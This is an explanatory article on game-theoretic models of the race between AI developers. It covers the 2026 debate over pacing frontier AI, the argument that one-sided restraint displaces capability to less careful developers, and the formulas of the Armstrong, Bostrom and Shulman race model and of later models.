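# AI race models and the risk of displacing capability to less careful developers

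## The displacement argument and its terms

AI race models are mathematical models of competition between AI developers. Each developer chooses how fast to build or how much to spend on precautions, and these choices together determine the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers use the models to study, among other things, when limiting some developers lowers the total danger and when it raises it. A limit that binds only careful developers may raise the danger through displacement, the shift of dangerous capability to developers who take fewer precautions.

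### The 2026 dispute over pacing

In the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the signatories thought no laboratory could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, took up the petition's phrase. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work has time to keep up. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally.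 The heads of rival developers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, voiced support, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

Opponents replied that whoever slows down gives up the lead. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that President Trump told reporters the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, while the Chinese government dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Rodriguez, in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei shares part of this concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected a complete halt, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

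Anthropic has nevertheless slowed some of its own work without waiting for its rivals. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei also announced that the company would delay pretraining (the first, large-scale stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, in a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Neither step binds any other company. Safety measures usually cover only some companies. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and described most risk management as still voluntary.

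### The argument in premises

Laid out step by step, the objection to one-sided restraint has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The restriction binds only some developers.
2. Part of the capability that those developers give up reappears at others.
3. The others take fewer precautions.
4. Therefore total risk rises.

The argument has no force against a common rule, meaning a restriction that binds every developer equally, because the first premise is false of such a rule. Commentators on pacing often don't make clear whether they mean a common rule or a restriction on only some developers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, the fear of displacement explains his opposition to a pause. Otherwise, his opposition has to rest on his other reasons,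 which are the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely.

The second premise has a plausible mechanism. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and attract customers, investors and researchers. The third premise assumes that the danger depends on who builds the AI. Amodei explicitly holds this view. He says that the risk varies with how carefully a developer trains, tests and safeguards its models, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

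Yet all three premises can be true while total risk falls. Suppose a careful developer gives up 100 units of some dangerous capability, each carrying one unit of risk, and 20 of them reappear at a developer where each carries three. The restriction removes 100 units of risk and adds 60. If 50 units reappear, it adds 150, and total risk rises. The outcome therefore depends on how much capability moves and how large the gap in precautions is. In this example, the restriction breaks even when a third of the capability reappears.

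The arithmetic also assumes that total risk is the sum of the risks at each developer. The result changes if total risk instead equals the risk at the most dangerous developer. Whatever the careful developer gives up then does nothing to reduce total risk, since that developer was never the most dangerous, and even the 20 units that reach the careless developer increase it. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a restriction and still disagree about whether it helps.

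### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | A rule, pause or pledge that limits dangerous AI capability at some developers but not all | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Displacement fraction (*d*) | The share of the restricted capability that reappears at developers outside the restriction | A company withdraws a hacking tool from 100 customers and 30 obtain an equivalent elsewhere: *d* = 0.3 |
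| Safety differential (*k*) | How many times more risk a unit of capability carries at the less careful developer than at the restricted one | One serious accident per 1,000 uses at the first company, four at the second: *k* = 4 |
| Hazard | The chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet | 2% a year |
| Diffusion | The flow of knowledge from a leading developer that speeds up those behind it | A follower trains its model on a leader's published outputs |

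The displacement fraction *d* covers only capability that the outside developers would not otherwise have had. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a common intuition that if the United States slows, China will continue at roughly the same rate and eventually take the lead. On that assumption, American capability falls below its earlier path, Chinese capability stays on its own path, and *d* is zero. The slowdown changes the order of arrival, so this version of the objection succeeds only if being first itself matters, for instance because only the developer that finishes first can cause the catastrophe. The slowdown then shifts the chance of finishing first, and if somebody is bound to finish, the other developers gain all of the chance that the restricted developer loses.

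Hazard is a rate, and turning it into a probability takes one more step. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a game-theoretic paper that takes the September debate as its starting point, write λ for the hazard. The chance that no disaster has happened by time *t* is

exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds),

so the hazards of successive moments accumulate in the exponent. A constant hazard of 2% a year gives an exponent of −0.2 after ten years, and hence about an 82% chance of having avoided disaster. Fudenberg and Koh set the hazard at zero as long as the most capable firm stays at or below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. Above the threshold there is a positive hazard, which does not shrink as the distance grows. A pause in their model therefore does not end the danger at once if capability is already too high. The existing systems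 go on producing risk until the threshold catches up.

Diffusion complicates any estimate of *d*, because a follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind another to face less wind. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy training data more cheaply a few months after its first release, and adopt methods already shown to work. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical, distillation is worth six months of progress to the Chinese laboratories. If American companies then hold each new model back for six more months, the followers lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between the two may hardly change.

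The effect of a restriction also depends on its form. A cap on computing power slows the leader's development of new models, while a delay in release lets development continue but keeps the finished model from customers and imitators.

### Why a race can make every team less careful

Race models rely on the Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory. It is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs, though the outcome may still be bad for every player.

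Consider two teams, A and B, competing for a prize worth 100. Each can be careful or can skimp on precautions in order to move faster. Teams that make the same choice have equal chances of winning, while a team that skimps against a careful rival wins nine times in ten. A careful winner causes no disaster. A winner that skimped causes one with probability 20%, and a disaster leaves both teams with nothing. The expected payoffs, with A's first, are:

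| | B is careful | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 10, 72 |
| A skimps | 72, 10 | 40, 40 |

The 72, for example, is a 90% chance of winning, times an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, times 100. A does better by skimping whatever B does, getting 72 rather than 50 if B is careful and 40 rather than 10 if B skimps. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both teams to skimp and get 40 each, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios said the AI companies were in. In this example, if only A becomes careful, the chance of disaster falls just from 20% to 18%, because B then wins 90% of the time.

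A shared rule removes the two unequal outcomes and leaves a choice between 50 each and 40 each. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* likewise argues that safety stops being a competitive disadvantage if the same rules apply to every frontier developer.

The dilemma depends on the numbers, however. If the chance that a skimping winner causes a disaster rises from 20% to 60%, a team that skimps against a careful rival expects 36, less than the 50 it gets from being careful, so mutual caution becomes an equilibrium. Mutual skimping remains an equilibrium too, since a team whose rival skimps gets 20 by skimping and only 10 by being careful. Both teams would prefer the careful equilibrium, but neither can move there alone. Fudenberg and Koh similarly argue that when two firms would both benefit from pacing, one firm cannot secure that outcome simply by slowing down, because its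 payoff depends on how its rival responds.

### Three effects of a restriction

Arguments about pacing tend to conflate three consequences of a restriction. The displacement argument is about one of these, the movement of capability from one developer to another. Displacement would occur if Anthropic's six-week delay led some customers to switch to a competitor, and the competitor used the revenue to train a stronger model than it would otherwise have built.

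Rivals may also tighten or loosen their own precautions, which changes the risk per unit of capability even if no capability moves between developers. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Carelessness at one company can therefore spread to another. Amodei believes that care spreads too, and calls the process a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. thezvi grants that this happens but doubts that the tradeoff is worthwhile. Anthropic stays near the front of the field to have this influence, and doing so also pushes others to build faster.

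A restriction may also delay when anyone reaches a dangerous level of capability, and Amodei rests much of his case on this delay. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then.

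One developer's restraint can delay a dangerous level of capability only until another developer reaches it. If the leader would have reached that level in January and its nearest rival in July, even a permanent halt by the leader delays it by six months at most, unless the rival slows down too. The rival might slow down partly because of diffusion, since a developer that learns from the leader's models has less to learn from when new ones stop appearing. A halt by a developer that would not have reached the level first causes no delay except through such indirect effects.

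### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical models derive consequences from stated assumptions. A race model can identify the conditions under which a restriction backfires and show that a seemingly general argument holds only for certain values of *d* or *k*, but it cannot supply those values. Calibrated simulations put estimates of real quantities, such as computing power or the size of a lead, into a model and calculate the consequences. Their results are specific, but they are subject to errors in both the model's structure and the estimates.

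Researchers can test the assumptions about behaviour in experiments that put people or language models into a race game. They observe whether the players cut precautions when a rival catches up, as the equilibrium analysis predicts. Because the researchers set the rules, they can change one condition at a time and attribute any difference in behaviour to it. But the stakes are small, and a student playing for a few dollars may not behave like the board of an AI company.

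Researchers doing field measurement can record what happens among actual developers and users, such as where customers go after a company withdraws a product, how far one country's models trail another's, or how often different companies' models comply with dangerous requests. These records bear directly on *d* and *k*. But nobody observes what the outside developers would have done without the restriction, so estimating *d* always involves a comparison with an imagined case. And since no AI catastrophe has occurred, researchers have to estimate *k* from lesser failures, assuming that a developer with more of those is also more likely to cause a disaster.

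## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model

In the two-team example above, both teams were equally able, and each could only be careful or skimp. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, allowed for any number of teams of unequal ability and let each choose any level of precaution, from none to total safety. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. It is now a standard reference for the general point that, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts it, the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Some of the more specific results from its formulas bear on what happens when a restriction slows only one team.

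### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. This AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster.

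A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

Enmity depends on how much a team fears disaster as well as on how it feels about its rivals. If winning is worth W to a team, losing to a safe rival L and a disaster D, then rescaling these values gives

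*e* = (W − L)/(W − D).

A team that values winning at 100, losing at 0 and disaster at −100 has an enmity of 0.5. If it values disaster at −900 instead, its enmity falls to 0.1, even though its attitude toward its rival hasn't changed. In the earlier two-team example, L and D were both 0, so *e* was 1.

The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops from total safety to none adds 1 to its score. If µ = 1, that brings the weakest possible team level with the strongest. If µ = 6, it closes only a sixth of the gap between them. Armstrong and colleagues think µ depends mostly on the technology, though they suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

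A team has a selfish reason to take some safety precautions. If it takes none, the world it wins is worth nothing, so it would often prefer a smaller chance of a more valuable prize. This reasoning comes from a note in *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which contains a version of the model. How much of its chance of winning a team gives up for safety depends on what it knows about its own and its rivals' capabilities, and Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases.

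### No information

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since all teams face the same problem, they choose the same safety level in the symmetric equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

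Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and now its AI is more likely to fail, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

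*es*/µ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = µ/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if µ/(*en*) is greater than 1. In words, a team goes on cutting precautions until the extra chance of beating a rival is worth no more than the added danger to a victory it would have had in any case. More competitors make that victory less likely, so each team has less to lose by cutting. The gain from cutting does not depend on the number of teams.

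The chance of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − µ/(*en*). With µ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 0% for two teams and 60% for five.

### Private information

In the second case each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', so it can adjust its safety to its capability. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team never gets a lower score than a less capable one, because it could always discard some of its capability. The most capable team therefore wins, and a team with capability *x* wins with probability (*x*/µ)^(*n*−1), the chance that all the others are less capable.

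A small cut in safety again costs a team ε times its chance of winning anyway. The gain is the chance that the cut carries the team past its strongest rival, multiplied by *es* as before. Setting gain equal to cost and simplifying gives

*e*(*n* − 1)*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′),

where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. This rate matters because stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety, which brings the teams' scores closer together than their capabilities. If safety rises by 0.25 for each unit of capability, scores rise by only 0.75, and a cut of 0.03 is enough to overtake a rival 0.04 more capable. The solution is a straight line,

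*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

up to the maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, for example, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability. A weak team seldom wins, so it loses little by gambling. A strong team expects to win, and by cutting corners it would mostly endanger its own success.

The chance of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* over the possible capabilities of the winner. Writing *a* for *en* − *e* + 1, the capability at which a team can afford total safety, it comes to

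- 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*a*) if µ is below *a*;
- *aⁿ*/((*n* + 1)µ*ⁿ*) if µ is *a* or more.

In this case, unlike the other two, adding teams can make the race safer. In a two-team race with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, only teams with a capability below 1.5 take any risk. The winner is below 1.5 only if both teams are, which has a probability of 1/16. The chance of disaster is then a third on average, so the total risk is about 2.1%. With five teams and the same values of *e* and µ, competition is fiercer and every team below 3 takes risks. But the probability that all five are below 3 is only 1/32, and the chance of disaster is then a sixth on average, so the total risk is about 0.5%.

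The exception holds only when ability matters much more than corner-cutting. At the same enmity with µ = 1, risk is 56% for two teams and 72% for five. By the formulas above, five teams are safer than two only when µ exceeds about 3.8. Armstrong and colleagues do not use this result to recommend splitting teams up. They say that splitting would help only in very specific situations, and that the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

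### Public information

In the third case, every team knows every team's capability. Cutting safety helps the second-ranked team only if the cut is large enough to bring it level with the leader, at which point the cut decides the race. The equilibrium therefore comes from comparing two options rather than from balancing small changes.

Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second-ranked team, and let *s* be the leader's safety. To overtake, the runner-up must set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and *s* − Δ is then also what it can expect to gain. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

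*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake it. This level is *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the leader's lead and *e* is the enmity, or 1 if Δ is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.5. To win, the runner-up would need a safety level below 0.1, which would make its expected payoff less than the 0.1 it can expect by letting the leader win.

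Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is

- 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ is below *e*;
- 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ*ⁿ*) if µ is *e* or more.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model, with the same payoffs, rule for the leader's safety and risk formula, to study a proposal that AI firms pledge part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Such a pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, which in the model has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. If the firms pledge half the prize and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the paper's formula multiplies enmity by 0.625. A leader that is ahead by 0.4 in a race with *e* = 1 would then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.64.

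The formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | *e* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

### The winner is not the least careful team

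The equilibria of the 2013 model do not fit a weakest-link account of risk, in which the most reckless developer decides everyone's fate. The paper is sometimes cited in support of that idea, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for instance, cites it in a passage warning that those who abandon safety may arrive first and that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome.

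With private information, safety rises with capability and the most capable team wins, so no team is more careful than the winner. This is also true with public information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model and recover the leader's safety of Δ/*e* as a limiting case. They also give the runner-up's safety as 1 − *e* times the leader's. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the runner-up's is 0.4. With no information, all teams are equally careful. In all three cases, the chance of disaster equals the risk taken by the most careful team, or by any one of them if several tie.

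Careless teams still matter, because the threat of being overtaken by them forces the winner to lower its safety standards. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 2, 1.6 and 1, with public information and *e* = 1. The leader is ahead by 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the second team, which was never going to win, drops out, the leader is ahead by 1, enough to take full safety precautions and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

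This account of careless teams assumes that the losers' systems are harmless. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous if a loser can also cause the disaster. With the same change, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, finds more situations in which pausing is the only equilibrium.

### Slowing the leader

A restriction can raise risk in this model even if the restricted team still wins and no capability moves to anyone else. Armstrong and colleagues do not report the figures below, which are calculated from their public-information formula.

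If two teams have *e* = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. A restriction that lowers the leader's capability by 0.2 and leaves the runner-up's unchanged cuts the lead to 0.4. The leader still wins, but its safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. The displacement fraction is zero, because the runner-up has gained nothing. The added risk comes entirely from the leader, which takes fewer precautions to make up for lost speed.

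Suppose that total safety would take a developer ten months of work. A lead of 0.6 is then six months, the lower end of David Sacks's estimate of the American lead, and the restriction is a two-month pause by the leader that its rival does not match.

The effect depends on the size of the initial lead. If the leader is ahead by 1.5, a restriction that cuts the lead to 1.2 changes nothing, because the leader chooses total safety at either lead. If the lead is 0.6, a restriction that reduces the leader's capability by 0.6 makes the two teams equal, and disaster becomes certain. A larger restriction lets the rival win, and risk falls again as the rival's lead grows. If the restriction reduces the original leader's capability by 1.6, the rival leads by 1 and chooses total safety.

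The last result seems at odds with the displacement argument's third premise, that the other developers take fewer precautions. In the 2013 model, all teams have the same preferences. The runner-up is less careful because it is behind, and it becomes more careful once it has a comfortable lead. Anyone who believes that a particular rival would be careless even with a long lead is adding an assumption to the model.

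In the model, a common rule that lowers both teams' capabilities by 0.2 leaves the lead, and hence the risk, unchanged. The rule brings no benefit because the model does not represent time, and so omits the extra time for safety research that Amodei hopes to gain from a slowdown.

A restriction may instead require the leader to take more precautions, as a company's own safety pledge does. With a lead of 0.4 and *e* = 1, an unrestricted leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If a rule holds the leader alone to 0.6, the runner-up can win with a level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to about 80%. If the rule requires total safety, the runner-up wins with a level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to about 40%. The stricter rule is safer here because the runner-up can give up less safety and still pass the slower leader.

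These results assume that everyone can see the exact gap and that the higher score always wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race in which a team can wait and learn. In that model, whether the laggard takes risks depends on how capable it is and how hostile the competitors are.

### Why more information can raise risk

Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that the race is safest when no team knows its own strength or its rivals'. A team without this information has to choose one level of safety for all circumstances. Because it always has a 1/*n* chance of winning, it always has something to lose by cutting precautions. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose, and one that learns a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. With two teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, risk is zero with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information.

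With private information, a disaster can happen only if the winner, and therefore every team, is weak. With public information, even strong teams can cause a disaster if the top two are nearly tied. For large µ, the risk in a race between n teams therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ in the private case but only to 1/µ in the public case. Doubling µ in a two-team race cuts the risk to a quarter with private information, but only to about half with public information.

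At low enmity, however, private information can be more dangerous than public information. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56% under private information and 42% under public information. A team that can see it is ahead by 0.5 or more chooses total safety, but a team that knows only its own strength gives up some safety in case its rival is close. For two teams at this enmity, public information becomes more dangerous once µ exceeds about 1.7.

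Because of this reversal, Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information only when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when luck helps decide the winner, public information is safer than private information in a wider range of cases.

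Emery-Xu and colleagues also look for both effects in the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, which showed the Americans publicly that they were behind, but not far behind. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme low priority, changed course, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated an arsenal that the Americans could not observe. The United States built up its missiles quickly, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. The theory allows for both results, since openness sped up the first race and secrecy sped up the second. But the cases mainly show governments changing their pace, and provide less evidence about precautions, which are the subject of the model.

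### Testing the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements they left out, including uncertain information, unequal levels of enmity between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. In the abstract of the journal version, they say that the paper's practical lessons depend on whether the results persist in more realistic models.

In the model, each team chooses its level of safety only once. One commenter on Armstrong's LessWrong post *AI arms race* objected that a laboratory may invest far more in safety once its leaders believe that their current work is dangerous. If so, learning about one's own progress could reduce risk, contrary to the model. A single choice also prevents a team from slowing down on condition that its rival does the same. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously and find that at intermediate hazard rates both racing and pacing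 are equilibria. In another of their models, firms notice only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If they can monitor each other fast enough, the firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium. Information about a rival's conduct can therefore make restraint possible, but teams in the 2013 model learn only about each other's capabilities.

All teams in the model have the same enmity. Without this assumption, in the public-information case with two teams, only the runner-up's enmity matters, because the leader's level of safety depends on whether the runner-up would choose to overtake. A leader with an enmity of 0.1, ahead by 0.4 of a rival with an enmity of 1, still has a 60% chance of disaster. If the rival's enmity is 0.4 or less, the leader can choose total safety, however hostile it is itself. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology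 or merging projects. By this calculation, such efforts should focus first on the runner-up's enmity.

In the model, a team can gain speed only by giving up safety. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that the two trade off so simply. He argued that customers may reward careful companies, and that AI that works closely with people over long periods may need to be safe to be useful. The formula can accommodate a partial version of his objection. If precautions slow a team half as much, the leader can take twice as much safety for the same lead, up to the maximum. At *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If precautions do not slow teams at all, every team chooses total safety and the race carries no risk. The size of the trade-off therefore matters at least as much as the size of the lead, but the model does not provide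 a value for it.

Finally, a disaster in the model is equally bad for every team. Bova and colleagues point out that the disaster need not be the end of the world, since the assumption also fits an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology. The assumption fails if an accident ruins only the company responsible and leaves the market to its rival. A runner-up that benefits from the leader's accidents has more reason to stay behind, so the leader can choose more safety without being overtaken. For example, with a lead of 0.4 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6 if the runner-up values the leader's failure at 0.5 rather than 0.

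Teams may still take precautions against a disaster that would hurt all of them. In the 2013 model, each team controls the safety of its own AI, and a worse disaster lowers *e* and leads teams to take more precautions. But each team counts only its own losses, so harm to people outside the race affects its choices only as far as the team cares about it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the cost of failure also enters every player's payoff, but the players race however large the catastrophe is.

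## Later race models and the effect of adding developers

In the 2013 model, adding teams usually makes each team less careful, because a team with many rivals has little to lose by taking risks. Later models keep the conflict between speed and safety but change what developers give up for safety, when they choose it and what decides the winner. In some of them, adding developers also increases the danger, but in one the danger is greatest with exactly two.

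### Firms with limited resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it causes "doom", an existential catastrophe. Doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

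The model holds the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. The firms then devote a larger share of the total to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does. A firm that owns all the resources has no reason to hurry except impatience, but competing firms also hurry to win the prize before the others do.

A small example with similar ingredients, which does not come from the paper, shows how this works. Let each firm have resources *R* and spend a share σ of them on speed. It reaches AGI at a rate of σ*R*, and its AGI causes doom with probability σ. A firm values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 0 and doom at −1, and it discounts the future at a rate of 1. With *n* identical firms, no firm can gain by changing its share when

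(1 − 4σ) + *R*σ[(*n* − 1) − (3*n* − 1)σ] = 0.

If the industry has 10 units of resources in total, the results are:

| Firms | Chance of doom | Expected payoff to each firm once AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | −0.13 |

### The critical market size

The last column of the table turns negative above three firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar cutoff in their own model, the critical market size. Firms expect to gain from AGI when there are fewer of them than this, but when there are more, they race even though they expect to lose. Dziuda explains in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the five-firm example, each firm's expected payoff at the start of the race is −0.09, but a firm that quit while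 the others carried on as before would expect −0.19.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls such conditions the "suicide region" and finds that a larger catastrophe widens it. In the example too, if the loss from catastrophe is ten times the value of the prize, the critical number falls from 3 to 2.1, so even three firms would race at an expected loss. According to the paper, well-designed private liability could still deter unsafe deployment.

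Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it lowers the chance of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical market size and raises it when there are more. In the example, raising each firm's resources from 1 to 10 lowers the chance of doom from 24% to 21% with two firms, leaves it at 25% with three and raises it from 27% to 28% with five.

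The sign changes because spending on speed both helps a firm beat its rivals and brings the end of the race forward. With two firms, each on balance wants AGI sooner, which is one reason to spend on speed. If both become richer, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so this reason matters less and they can spend a larger share on safety. With five firms, each would rather AGI came later, which is a reason to spend less on speed. If all five become richer, a single firm that holds back delays AGI very little, so this reason weakens.

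A cap on computing power can raise risk in an industry with few firms, even if no capability moves elsewhere. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

### One firm's commitment and a cautious entrant

UChicago Harris reports that, in the model, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should respond by slowing down. In the example with two firms and 5 units each, if a rule limits one firm to a speed share of 10%, the other cuts its share from 22% to about 20%, although no rule binds it. The total chance of doom falls from 22% to 16%. This is the opposite of what the displacement argument predicts, but it depends on rivals believing the commitment.

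Adding firms increases risk in this model, but a cautious public developer can be an exception. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding one improves welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that puts safety ahead of speed could offer a safer path to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

In the example, adding a public project has a more mixed effect on the private firms' caution. A public project that never causes doom and advances at a rate of 0.5, about as fast as each of five private firms, lowers the chance of doom from 27% to 23%. With two private firms, the same project lowers it from 22% to 18%. Most of the improvement comes from the races that the public project wins. The five private firms become slightly more careful because they expected AGI to leave them worse off and would welcome a safe end to the race. The two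 private firms become slightly less careful because a public success would deprive them of a prize they expected to enjoy. A public project too slow to win would do little good in either case.

### Why two developers may be the worst number

A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached a different conclusion about numbers. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets *N* players each choose how powerful a technology to build. A catastrophe destroys all of them if the most powerful version exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Otherwise they compete for a prize, and a player that chose power *x* wins with probability

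*xᵃ* / (the sum of all players' *xᵃ*),

where a larger *a* gives the strongest player a greater advantage. The catastrophe costs each player 1, and the prize is worth π, which may differ between players.

Total risk here depends only on the least restrained player. Anyone below that level can become stronger without adding to the danger, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level, even if they value the prize differently. The player that values it most determines what this level is. If the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to *x*, then in the safest equilibrium it equals

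1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*)/((*N* − 1)*a*π)],

where π is the highest value that any player places on the prize. With π = 0.1 and *a* = 3, the chance is 6.7% for two players, 6.1% for three and 4.5% for five. With *a* = 30, it is 42%, 39% and 32%. A single developer, with nobody to beat, would choose a safer level.

Adding players reduces the risk because a small increase in power is less likely to decide a contest with many entrants, while a player that dies in a catastrophe loses just as much however many rivals it had. Polborn proves that two players are the worst case as long as no player values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe. But he notes that maximal recklessness by everyone is also always an equilibrium, and is the only one if being strongest is decisive enough.

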